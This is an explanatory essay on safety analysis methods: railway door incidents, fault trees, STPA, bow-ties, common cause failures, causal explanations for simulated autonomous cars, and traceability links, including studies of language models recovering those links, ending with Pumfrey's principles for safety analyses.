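*Train departed with doors open, Warren Street* (2012), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concerns a Victoria line train on the London Underground. Its doors had sensitive edges, designed to apply the brakes if the doors trapped a thin object. On 11 July 2011 this system activated at Oxford Circus, and the train operator could not reset it. He disabled the interlock that prevents the train from starting with open doors, and at the next station he forgot to close them. Another safety system closed the doors when the train reached 8 km/h, but by then the leading doors had entered the tunnel while still open. Nobody was hurt.

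An indicator light had probably misled the operator. A modification that let operators override the sensitive edges had changed how the light worked. RAIB also found that he lacked competence in handling the system and that nobody had noticed this.

On 1 September 2018, a Jubilee line train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open and reached 62 km/h. RAIB's *Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019) concludes that faults elsewhere on the train had probably overloaded the control system, so some doors opened without a command. According to a report by TfL, London's transport authority, the operator meant to use the emergency door control but turned the switch that cuts out the interlock. The rule book forbade moving a train at a station in that state, but the train's design allowed it. There was no audible warning, contrary to London Underground's standards.

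RAIB did not attribute either departure to a faulty encoder or faulty infrared sensors. An analyst could add another minimal cut set to the fault tree, in which somebody has bypassed the interlock and the operator overlooks the open doors. That would describe both incidents, but the oversight would appear as a basic failure, and the analyst might assign it a probability as if it occurred at random. The Warren Street operator's mistake had causes that London Underground could address, including the light.

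An FMEA might have revealed the control system overload on the Jubilee line, because the overload began with faults. It would have been less likely to reveal the problem with the Warren Street light, which apparently worked as the modification intended. STPA fits Warren Street best, since it treats the operator as a controller and the light as feedback that could mislead him about the state of the train. But this judgment is made in hindsight, and an STPA team examining the modification beforehand could still have overlooked the light.

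### Accidents without a failed component

Leveson and Thomas object more generally that fault trees and FMEA assume engineers can break a system into parts, study the parts separately and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect each other through feedback or other indirect interactions. Those conditions held well enough for older electromechanical equipment. In systems with a lot of software, parts that all meet their requirements can interact dangerously, and a chain of failures cannot represent this because no part has failed.

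In one example, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

This is still a chain of events, and easy to follow: the legs unfold, the sensors send a false signal, the software registers a landing and the engines stop. No part breaks, so the example counts against methods that accept only failures as causes much more than against tracing causes step by step. A fault tree could include "requirements omit sensor noise" as one of its events.

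An analyst has to think of a cause before adding it to a fault tree. Thomas points out that the tree records conclusions the analyst has reached by other means and offers little help in reaching them. He shows part of a fault tree for aircraft collisions that includes an alert that is never displayed and one that the air traffic controller takes for a false alarm, but not one that the controller fails to see. He also doubts that a probability for a flawed requirement would mean much, since anyone who knows about the flaw should fix it.

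Feedback loops are harder to express as a chain. A low accident rate can make an organisation complacent and lead it to cut budgets and oversight, which raises the accident rate again. An analyst can write out one cycle of this loop as a sequence, but the starting point is arbitrary, and the sequence hides that the low accident rate contributed to the later rise.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA and so are not neutral, say that in every comparison it has found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, each on a different system. On average, 44% of the software safety requirements that the students reported came from STPA, 33% from FMEA and 23% from fault tree analysis. STPA also covered more types of requirement but took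 the longest, at 116 minutes of the two hours allowed, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault tree analysis.

The experiment supports the view that STPA gives beginners more ideas, at least about software. It does not show that STPA finds everything the other techniques do. The three percentages add up to 100, so they measure each technique's share of the reported requirements, not how many relevant ones it missed.

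### How traceable an STPA analysis is

Leveson and Thomas tell STPA analysts to end each entry with a bracketed reference to the entry it came from. For the train door, the requirement to command the doors closed before the train moves would refer to the unsafe control action of failing to do so. That entry would refer to the hazard of open doors away from a platform, and the hazard would refer to the loss, a person's injury or death. A reviewer can then trace the requirement back to the harm it is meant to prevent.

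A reference from an unsafe control action to a hazard carries less information than a minimal cut set. It shows that the action can lead to the hazard in the worst case, but does not show what else has to go wrong or how likely that is. Analysts are supposed to list the action even if a safeguard already exists. This is sensible when they are looking for dangers, but a reviewer who wants to know whether one fault or three would put a passenger at risk also needs something like a fault tree.

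The explanations of why an unsafe control action might occur are also harder to check. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes don't engage because the controller has received no touchdown signal. The possible reasons include a wet runway, a delayed signal, a crosswind and failed sensors, and the list ends with "Etc." A reviewer can't tell whether the analysts considered the remaining reasons or stopped there. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. The structure should expose a category that nobody has examined, but analysts could still miss reasons within a category.

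Some causal chains barely appear in a control loop. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that their diagrams don't usually show which components are close together or how a fire would spread. On the Nimrod, a hot duct ran through a bay where fuel could collect. A diagram of commands and feedback would probably not have shown that, so somebody would still have had to look at the aircraft's layout.

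## Where a countermeasure breaks the chain

Once analysts have traced a causal chain, they can use a counterfactual test to find the link on which a countermeasure acts. They assume that the cause is present and the countermeasure is working, then ask whether the hazard still follows. In the bath example, the mixing valve keeps the water safe even when the thermostat sticks, so it acts on the link between the tank and the tap. The same valve on the kitchen tap would fail the test, however well it worked, because it would not affect the bath water.

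Some countermeasures act before the cause or after the hazard, so the test has to start earlier or end later. A better thermostat doesn't help once it has stuck, so the test has to start with whatever makes thermostats stick, such as limescale. A parent who checks the water with an elbow doesn't cool it but may keep the child out of it, so the test has to end with the injury.

The test applies to countermeasures an older idea about causes, that A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this idea to the philosopher David Lewis and gives a standard difficulty with it. Two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. The forest would have burned without the first match, and also without the second, so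 on this definition neither match caused the fire.

A countermeasure that removes one cause may not prevent a hazard if another cause is enough to produce it. If a thermostat sticks and somebody has also turned the dial too far, replacing the thermostat may change nothing, although it would have worked if the thermostat had been the only fault. Reports of a countermeasure test should therefore state which other causes were present.

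### Preventing, detecting, containing and warning

Many trains have a traction interlock, a circuit that keeps the train from moving off with its doors open. RAIB's *Train door incident on the West Coast Main Line, 19 July 2011* (2011) describes one. Switches detect the position of each door, and the driver cannot apply power or release the brakes unless the doors are closed. This prevents the hazard. If a switch detects an open door while the train is already moving, the circuit cuts the power and applies the brakes. By then the hazard exists, so the circuit can only contain it, by shortening the time in which somebody could fall out.

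Detecting a problem does not prevent an accident unless someone or something acts on it. CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, requires an active safety measure to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. A sensor only detects the problem, and a warning leaves the decision and the action to a person, who has to notice the warning, understand it and respond in time. To apply the counterfactual test to a warning light, the engineer must therefore say what the train operator will do when the light comes on. The light can also mislead the operator, as the one at Warren Street probably did.

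Exactly what a device detects also matters. RAIB investigated a Class 321 train that ran between Shenfield and Hockley, in Essex, with one door leaf open. Two screws had worked loose and fallen out, detaching the leaf from its drive mechanism. The interlock's switch sensed a rod in that mechanism, and the rod had moved to the closed position as usual. The interlock could stop a train whose door mechanism had stayed open, but it could not break this chain, which passed through a part that the switch did not sense.

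A countermeasure may serve several of these functions. Pumfrey's thesis ranks remedies in order of preference. Anyone writing a safety argument should at least specify which function they are claiming, since "the door sensors mitigate the hazard" could mean any of them.

### Bow-ties and barriers

Engineers often use a bow-tie diagram to show where countermeasures intervene. The knot is the top event, the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. The threats that could cause it are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Introduction to BowTie* places preventive controls between the threats and the top event, and recovery controls between the top event and the consequences.

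The word "hazard" can confuse readers of safety cases. In most bow-ties, it means the dangerous thing itself, such as a moving train full of passengers. The hazard in the narrower sense, such as a train departing with open doors, is the top event.

Controls on the direct path from threat to consequence are also called barriers. CCPS requires each barrier on the left to be able to stop the threat completely on its own, while a barrier on the right need only reduce the harm. All barriers must be effective, independent of one another and auditable. By this standard, a door sensor is only part of a barrier, but an interlock that senses the door and holds the brakes on can be a whole one.

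The survey *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) treats a barrier in a bow-tie as an AND gate in a fault tree, so a failure goes further only if the barrier fails too. Adding a barrier adds one more failure to each cut set on its path. If the analyst adds a barrier and those cut sets stay the same, the barrier is in the wrong place.

Barriers have their own weaknesses, which bow-ties show as escalation or degradation factors. One example is the bypass switch on a door interlock. *The train could be moved with the carriage doors open*, a page from Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB), reports that Metro Trains Melbourne proposed circuit changes and a key-operated override switch after one of its trains proved able to move with its doors open. A driver could still override the interlock but would have to take an extra step. The key protects the interlock, and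 the interlock keeps the train from leaving with its doors open.

In *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Bowtie* (2022), a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization found bow-ties most valuable for hardware and simple systems. It saw a significant risk of oversimplifying highly automated systems, because the diagram assumes that causes follow one another in a line. The panel also noted that bow-ties often rest on expert opinion for lack of data, so different users may draw different diagrams.

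### Measuring whether a barrier works

A barrier's position on the diagram shows where it should act. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a measure of how reliably it does so, called integrity, which is the probability that the barrier does its job in a given scenario and operating context. The paper connects integrity to safety indicators, each of which combines something staff can count with a threshold and a period or number of operations.

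In one example, an aircraft taxis by itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors. The top event is straying too far from the centreline, and the consequence is running off the side of the runway. One threat is something obscuring the centreline markings. A barrier called perception failover is supposed to disengage the neural network when the aircraft deviates too far.

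In the example's illustrative numbers, this barrier works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated integrity is 0.75. The indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. To free up the runway sooner, the operator then lets the aircraft deviate further before the barrier acts. Measured against the original requirement, the barrier now fails in four of ten operations. Under Denney and Pai's Bayesian model, updating the estimate amounts to adding up the counts:

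integrity = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71

They also raise the probability of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067. Together, the two changes raise the probability of running off the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, although the risk stays in the same category. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000. This rise could happen without any aircraft leaving the runway, so everyone might still think the system is as safe as before. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift.

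The example probably overestimates the barrier's integrity. It counts the six operations without a failure as successes, but the new probability for obscured markings assumes that the markings were visible in those six operations, so the barrier was not tested. If only the four operations with obscured markings count, the barrier failed every time, and its estimated integrity drops to 24/36, or 0.67. Measuring a barrier's integrity therefore requires recording how often the threat occurred as well as how often the barrier failed.

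### When safeguards fail together

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official French report, somebody had rinsed the aircraft with high-pressure water three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly. Water got into at least two of them and froze during the flight, fixing their readings at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are typical of cruising flight. The pilots then deliberately slowed down to test the automatic stall protection, which never activated because the two sensors were stuck. The crew's lack of training for such check flights and flying too low for the test also contributed to the accident.

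Engineers call this a common cause failure. They often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of a component's failures also disable its counterpart. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses the model to study safety equipment on oil and gas installations.

The train door shows how much shared failures can matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier fault tree, somebody tries to start the train with a door open, and each of two sensors wrongly reports "closed" with a probability of 0.001. With independent failures, the probability that both are wrong was 1 in a million. If 5% of the failures are shared, it is

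P(both wrong) = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 5.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, the shared failures. The following table compares some possible improvements.

| Design (invented numbers) | Probability that the train leaves with a door open |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, all failures independent | 1 in a million |
| Two sensors, 5% of failures shared | 5.1 in 100,000 |
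| The same, with each sensor ten times better | 5 in a million |
| Original sensors with shared failures, plus a detector of disagreement | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| Original sensors with shared failures, plus an independent interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands | 5.1 in 100 million |

Making each sensor ten times more reliable reduces the probability only about tenfold, because 5% of the remaining failures still affect both sensors. If the failures were independent, the reduction would be a hundredfold. The interlock reduces the probability a thousandfold because it must also fail before the train can leave.

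The disagreement detector compares the two sensors and raises an alarm if one reports "open" and the other "closed". But the train can leave with an open door only if both sensors report "closed", and the detector raises no alarm when they agree. The hazard would still follow from this cause even if the detector worked perfectly and passed every test in which testers disconnected each sensor in turn. The detector might reveal one broken sensor in time for repair before the other breaks, but cases where the sensors break separately account for less than 2% of the total.

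Comparing sensors can even make matters worse. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 stuck at similar values. The flight computer was programmed to accept two values that agreed, so it rejected the correct value from the third sensor. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that the aircraft's stall protection then lowered the nose unnecessarily.

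Shared failures may also be more common than designers assume. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and suggested values of β between 11% and 20% for various types of equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. The fraction varied widely, and some installations had no shared failures for certain components. The data concern groups of similar components, so they may overstate the problem for a train door with two different kinds of sensor. But if β were 15%, the study's suggested value for gas detectors, the probability in the example would be about 15 in 100,000.

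The interlock's thousandfold improvement depends on its independence too. If the interlock takes the door's position from one of the same two sensors, it will be wrong whenever they both are, so it adds nothing. It needs its own switch, preferably one that senses the door itself. Operators can also bypass the interlock. If they do so in 1 in 100 of these departures, again an invented number, the probability rises to about 5.6 in 10 million, eleven times what it was. Even that figure is optimistic, because it is correct only if bypasses are unrelated to the state of the doors. On both of the London trains that left with open doors, the operator bypassed the interlock while trying to deal with a door problem.

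### Sufficient and necessary explanations

A controller fault, like a sensor fault, can lead to an open door on a moving train. The earlier fault tree gave it an invented probability of 1 in 100,000. With this path included, sensors that are ten times better leave a total probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. An interlock independent of both the sensors and the controller reduces the total to about 6 in 100 million, because it blocks both paths.

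In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (October 2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues distinguished precisely between explaining how a failure can happen and finding what would avoid it. They studied simulated cars that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They treated the network as a black box, so they could only add or remove obstacles, rerun the simulation and see whether the car crashed in the same way.

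A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene stops the car from failing in the same way. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset meets the same definition.

In their example, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, since the same crash happens with only those three on the track. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, so these two are a necessary explanation, although they wouldn't cause the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would obviously prevent that particular crash too, but the researchers did not find this interesting.

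A sufficient explanation therefore describes one way for the failure to happen. It helps testers reproduce a rare crash, since they can keep the obstacles in it and vary the rest. It doesn't point to a remedy, because breaking up one sufficient set may leave another. Only a necessary explanation shows what a remedy needs to establish, that changing the things in it removes the failure while the rest of the scene stays the same. This is the counterfactual test applied to a combination of changes.

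Minimal cut sets are the fault tree's counterpart to sufficient explanations. In a coherent tree, where an extra failure never makes the system safer, analysts who have all the minimal cut sets can derive the remedies from them, because a remedy must prevent at least one failure in each set. For the hot-water tank, keeping the relief valve working is enough, because its failure is in all three sets. This method doesn't work for the simulated car, because removing an obstacle can send the car on a new course and into a different obstacle. The researchers therefore had to search for necessary explanations by simulation.

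Testing every combination of obstacles quickly becomes impractical. The algorithm first removes random groups of obstacles in 50 trial runs. It then gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation found that contains it. An obstacle whose removal is enough by itself scores 1, and an obstacle that must be removed together with one other scores 1/2. The algorithm removes obstacles in order of their scores until the crash changes or disappears, and then discards any removals that were not needed.

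Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 15 track configurations in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 crashes per configuration and 15 to 19 obstacles per crash. They did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car had hit. The algorithm needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every group, but the reduction varied widely. In one group of LiteRacer crashes it took 161 runs instead of 442, while in one MetaDrive group it took 324 instead of 340.

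They also used necessary explanations to find small changes that would avoid each crash, moving only the obstacles in the explanation. They compared this with random changes and with DeCaF, an existing method that learns a model from passing and failing runs, allowing each method up to 400 simulation runs. On LiteRacer, the new method and random changes always avoided the original crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. No method always succeeded on the harder MetaDrive tracks, but the new one had the highest success rate throughout. Its changes were also the smallest in almost every setting. At least on LiteRacer, the small size of the changes is therefore a stronger argument for using necessary explanations than the success rate.

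The related paper *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) considers the size of the change directly. It lets obstacles move by any distance, so an obstacle that only has to move slightly to prevent the crash can count as more responsible than one that has to move a long way.

A necessary explanation is not a demonstrated mitigation. The definition requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so a change that replaces one crash with another would qualify, and engineers would have to check separately for new hazards. Each explanation also concerns a single crash on a single track. And a carmaker can't remove obstacles from the roads, so it has to change the car, but an explanation made up of obstacles doesn't show what in the neural network made the car steer into them.

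## What a trace link proves and how it is kept current

Even a sound analysis of where a countermeasure acts is little use if a reviewer can't find it or if the design has since changed. Engineers therefore record trace links, which are relations between two items, such as a hazard and a requirement or a requirement and a test. Traceability is the degree to which people can establish such relations between the products of a project. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, links should work in both directions. Engineers can then follow them down from a requirement to the design, code and tests to find requirements that nobody has implemented, and up from the code to find functions that no requirement justifies.

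Links differ in how much they record. A bare link records only that two items are related, such as the hazard of scalding water and the mixing valve. A typed link also records the kind of relation. For example, a stuck thermostat *causes* the hazard, the valve *mitigates* it, and a test *verifies* the valve. A reasoned link adds the reason the relation holds. The valve mitigates the hazard because it adds cold water between the tank and the tap, however hot the tank gets. Only a reasoned link identifies the point of intervention, which is needed to demonstrate mitigation.

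### A complete row for an undemonstrated mitigation

Many projects keep bare links in a traceability matrix, a table that matches hazards and requirements with the items that address them. A row for the train door might look like this.

| Hazard | Safety requirement | Design element | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train departs with open doors | SR2: prevent the train from moving while the doors are not locked | Detector that raises an alarm if the two door sensors disagree | Disconnect each sensor in turn and check for an alarm | Passed |

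Every cell is filled in, so a tool that looks for gaps would find none, and the test result is correct. But this is the detector from the earlier comparison of designs, and it barely reduces the hazard because it does not trigger when both sensors wrongly report "closed".

Typed links might not expose the problem, since an engineer could label the detector "mitigates" in good faith. It would be harder to write down a reason, because the engineer would have to complete a sentence such as "when both sensors wrongly report 'closed', the detector keeps the train from leaving by...", which can't be done. An engineer could still avoid this difficulty by writing about a single broken sensor, which the detector does reveal. The link should therefore run from the countermeasure to a specific cause or minimal cut set, and not just to the hazard.

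A full matrix proves that somebody has assigned a requirement, a design element and a test to every hazard on the list. An empty cell is a warning, and on a large project nobody would notice the missing item by reading the safety argument.

### The links assessors need and the links projects keep

In *Safety Evidence Traceability*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues identify ten kinds of link that a project needs to keep to and from its safety evidence. They drew on a review of 216 publications, a survey with 52 participants and their experience in industry. Some links connect evidence to the claims it supports and to the arguments that justify using it. Others record its history, including who produced it, by what technique, in which version, and where else it has been reused. If a component turns out to have a fault, engineers can follow the reuse links to every other project that contains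 it.

Their model distinguishes an artefact, such as a test report, from evidence, which is an artefact that someone uses in relation to a particular claim. The same artefact can support one claim and challenge another. For example, the detector's test report is good evidence that the alarm sounds when the sensors disagree, but poor evidence that the train can't leave with its doors open. A matrix with one cell for the report doesn't show this difference.

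Nair and colleagues then compared the model with documents from one automotive and two railway projects. One hazard log had more than 500 entries and more than 2,500 links from safety requirements to six other types of artefact. The researchers found every type of item and relation in their model somewhere in the documents. Despite the thousands of links, the safety cases did not state their arguments explicitly, so the researchers had to extract them. They also found no evidence against any claim, perhaps because they saw only the final documents, and they advised practitioners to look for such evidence to guard against confirmation bias. Three projects are too few to show how common either gap is.

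Regulators often don't get complete links either. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mader, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration and found nine widespread traceability problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate the products' safety in good time. *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (Rempel, Mäder and colleagues, 2015) automated this kind of check. Its method extracts the types of artefact and link that a guideline prescribes, then looks for missing, redundant or inconsistent links in a project's data. None of the seven safety-critical systems evaluated fully conformed to the guidelines that applied to it.

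A text from a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, gives two reasons why guidelines prescribe traceability. Traceability is an indirect sign that developers followed good practice, and it can show more directly that they explored specific hazards and that the product addresses them. An automated gap analysis is useful for the first purpose, but it can't establish that the product addresses a hazard, because the train row would pass if the guideline prescribed only those columns.

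### Following a change through the links

A safety argument can become false when the system it describes changes, even if no one edits the argument. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid divide the response into a damage phase, in which engineers find out what the change affects, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument. Their account draws on published work and discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce.

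Suppose parts fail in service more often than a fault tree assumed. The engineers mark the fault tree in the GSN diagram with a cross. They then follow the arrows up to each claim that relies on it, and to the claims that rely on those, and decide whether each one still holds. If one doesn't, they might repair the argument with a new analysis or a design change. The repair can damage other parts of the argument, so the engineers may have to repeat the checks and repairs several times.

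Noticing the change can be the hardest step. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in British train cabs that warns of a signal passed at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers act on the buzzer, but if it sounds more often than necessary, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. Comparing two versions of the train's design would not reveal this change, because the design is the same. If nobody wrote the assumption down, the diagram has no item to mark with a cross. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, proposes recording thresholds for selected safety requirements in "safety contracts" and comparing them with operating data, which could catch this change in behaviour if somebody had set a threshold for it.

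Links can also flag claims that a change does not affect. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an existing link-based method whose users have to eliminate false alarms by inspecting the meaning of the system and the argument by hand. False alarms are to be expected with bare links, which show only that a change might affect a claim. To decide whether it does, users need to know the reason for the link.

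### A drone with old airspace data

The DroneResponse system uses drones in emergencies, for example to search for missing people. A drone that flies itself into restricted airspace could cause an accident with an airliner or a medical flight. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) use this hazard in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* to show how a design change affects a safety case.

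Their fault tree includes the basic fault "Drone operates on stale restricted-airspace data". A link connects it to safety requirement UAV-1387, which requires a drone in autonomous mode to fetch restricted-airspace data from LAANC, a US system that provides airspace information to drone operators. In the original design, UAV-1388, the drone fetched the data continuously during flight. A more economical design, UAV-1413, replaced it, and the drone now fetches the data each time it plans a new flight path.

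The analysis of this change has four steps:

1. A tool called SAFA compares the two versions of the system. It shows the old design and its code in red and the new ones in green.
2. The links lead from the changed design to UAV-1387, and from there to the fault of stale data.
3. Warnings spread up the fault tree and into the safety case, which uses the whole tree as evidence that the airspace hazards are mitigated.
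4. A safety analyst decides whether that claim is still true.

The tool can do most of the first three steps, but the fourth is difficult even in this small example. Both designs fetch the data, so the new one arguably satisfies UAV-1387 as written, and an engineer could link it to the requirement as before. But the data can now be as old as the current flight path.

Whether this matters depends on why the engineers expected the original design to work. Suppose they had recorded that authorities can close airspace during a flight, and that continuous checks would reveal a closure within a minute. That reason no longer applies, so the claim fails until somebody restores the protection, perhaps by limiting how old the data may be. If they had instead recorded that the authorities announce every closure a day ahead, and that the drone plans a new path before each short flight, the claim would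 survive. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang leave the decision to the analyst, but an analyst with only the links could not tell these invented cases apart.

Repeating the old tests might not help either. The fault tree also links the drone's entry into restricted airspace to an acceptance test. If testers mark the restricted zone in the data before take-off, a drone with either design should avoid it. Only a test that closes airspace during the flight would reveal the difference between the designs.

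Agrawal and Cleland-Huang propose asking developers for a rationale whenever they change a design decision that links directly to a fault tree. An on-screen form has fields for reasons, alternatives and arguments, and a prototype plug-in prompts for similar explanations when somebody changes the code. The timing is sensible because developers still remember their reasons. But the reason for a change may not explain why the countermeasure still works. For example, a developer could truthfully write "Continuous checks use too much battery" without explaining how the new design handles stale data. The form would be more useful for the safety case if it also had a field for how the new design prevents the linked fault. The paper illustrates the proposal with examples but does not measure whether it helps analysts make better decisions.

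### Links from language models

Maintaining thousands of links by hand is slow, and researchers have tried for decades to automate it. Early programs matched words across documents, while recent ones use large language models. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that all these methods recover links retrospectively. A model can therefore propose a plausible reason for a link, but if the designers never recorded their reason, the model can't check its own against theirs.

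*TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to safety documents. It covers requirements for the fault codes that a car's electronics record when, for example, an expected message doesn't arrive. Engineers at an industrial partner had made 2,132 links between general requirements and detailed system requirements. Two of the researchers checked every link and found that 219, about 10%, were invalid. Some errors in such data come from human mistakes, and others from requirements that changed after someone linked them.

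The researchers then tested whether language models could find the invalid links. Accuracy is misleading here because a program that called every link valid would be right about 90% of the time. Without examples, Claude 2 was 90.6% accurate but caught only 2.5% of the invalid links. The researchers' own method, TVR, gives the model three valid and three invalid links similar to the one being checked. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TVR was 98.9% accurate and caught 93% of the invalid links. The share caught fell to 75% when the examples came only from requirements worded in a different style. TVR also proposed 502 missing links, of which 85.5% were correct.

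However, Niu and colleagues told the model to check only whether the detailed requirement covered the right message or signal, and to answer yes or no. This suits their purpose of finding mismatched requirements, but it does not test the reason for a link. The train row could pass a similar check because every item in it concerns the door sensors.

*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested explanations of trace links, though for ordinary software. Three models linked the documentation of two open-source projects to the code and explained each link. At least 87% of the links each model proposed were correct, but the models found only 47% to 75% of the existing links. Of the explanations for correct links, 43% to 71% were fully correct, depending on the model and project, and more than 97% were at least partly correct. The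 figures for explanations are less certain because another language model graded them.

Most of the faulty explanations left something out. In one example, a model's explanation included that a function retrieves results but omitted that it delivers them in pages. Such an omission may be harmless in a software manual. In a safety case, "the detector checks the door sensors" would also be partly correct, but it would omit the essential detail that the detector responds only when the sensors disagree.

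The models also had trouble with chains of several links. They got fewer than 2% of the endpoints wrong, but their success in identifying the exact links in between ranged from 13% to 80%. This is a serious weakness for causal chains, because a countermeasure acts on one of those intermediate links.

These error rates probably overstate those of current models, since both studies used models from early 2025 or before. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.5 along with DeepSeek-R1 on finding and explaining links in an industrial case study, and had people assess the explanations. Across this and a second study of smaller models on other tasks, performance ranged from moderate to high, and no model was consistently best. The material was general software project documents, so the explanations did not have to show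 how a countermeasure stops a hazard.

Another approach is to create the links during design, so that nobody has to recover them later. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), several language model agents turn requirements into system models, and one of them records which requirement led to which element. For one small part of the design, the links matched an expert's 18 links exactly with all three models tested, but with two of the models, a third of the requirements for that part had no link. An agent that records links could also record its reasons for them, and evaluators could test those reasons by including countermeasures that pass their own tests but leave the hazard in place, like the disagreement detector.

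## Pumfrey's principles and the two methods built on them

The reason recorded on a trace link usually comes from a hazard analysis, so it can't be better than that analysis. In the 1990s David Pumfrey, a doctoral student at the University of York, studied what makes a safety analysis of a computer system worth relying on. Gleirscher and Carlan cite his thesis when they complain about asserted mitigations.

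Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, argues that we can state principles for designing effective safety analysis techniques for computer systems, and that these principles help people develop sound techniques for new problems. The thesis is about methods of analysis, so it can't show how common bare assertions of mitigation are in safety cases. But it does describe one way they arise. Engineers predict how a system might fail, show that the design copes with those failures, and then present the prediction as evidence that the finished system is safe.

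### The nine principles

Pumfrey took his principles partly from techniques that had worked in other industries and partly from projects he had observed, many of them at British Aerospace. He wrote that many of the principles were "unashamedly based on frustration" with proposals that ignored what industry needed. In brief, they are:

1. Safety analysis must have value as part of the engineering process, so it has to arrive in time and somebody has to use the results.
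2. Method is more important than notation, because a good diagram can't make up for poor thinking.
3. Techniques should be as simple as possible.
4. Techniques should guide analysts without constraining them unnecessarily.
5. The role of each technique should be clear.
6. Safety analysis starts at the level of the whole system.
7. Projective analyses, which predict failures early in order to set requirements and choose designs, are the key to software safety.
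8. Safety analyses must consider both hardware and software.
9. Techniques should use concepts and models that engineers already know.

Pumfrey's principles are rules for designing techniques such as fault tree analysis, whereas the later York principles by Hawkins and colleagues apply to the software itself.

The fourth principle is relevant to the traceability matrix with no empty cells, because a rule against empty cells can produce false entries. Engineers in several industrial studies admitted to Pumfrey that they had invented details or accepted default values because their software would not let them continue until every field was filled.

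He illustrates the first principle with an analyst who gave a design team a complex 20-page fault tree with no commentary. Its conclusion was "no derived requirements identified", meaning that the analysis had produced no new safety requirements. But the analyst had made many assumptions about redundancy, fault detection and management, and component reliability, each of which was effectively a safety requirement. The analyst thought they were obvious from the tree, but the design team took the conclusion as permission to change the design however it liked.

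The same thing could happen with the train door. In its fault tree, the optical encoder and the infrared sensors must both fail before the train can leave with an open door. This is correct only if the train has both kinds of sensor and they fail independently. A design team that hadn't been given these conditions as requirements might save money by running both kinds of sensor from one power supply. The fault tree would then not match the design, and a safety case that cited it would be wrong about the train.

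### Predicted failures and achieved safety

Pumfrey's fifth principle, that each technique should have a clear role, depends on the difference between projective and confirmatory analysis. Engineers use projective analysis while they can still change the design cheaply. They use confirmatory analysis later to check whether the system they built is as safe as required.

Functional failure analysis is a common projective technique in which engineers take each function of a proposed design and ask what would happen if it failed in various ways. Pumfrey found that software companies often used the results as evidence of safety, on the grounds that the design dealt acceptably with every predicted failure. He called this argument flawed because it lacks evidence that the real system fails in the predicted ways and that the finished product responds to those failures as the design requires.

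Suppose analysts predict that a door sensor might stop sending its signal, and the designers respond by keeping the train at the platform whenever the signal is missing. The analysis would not reveal whether the real sensor might also fail in a way nobody predicted, such as sending "closed" continuously, or whether the programmers had made a mistake in the code that checks for a missing signal.

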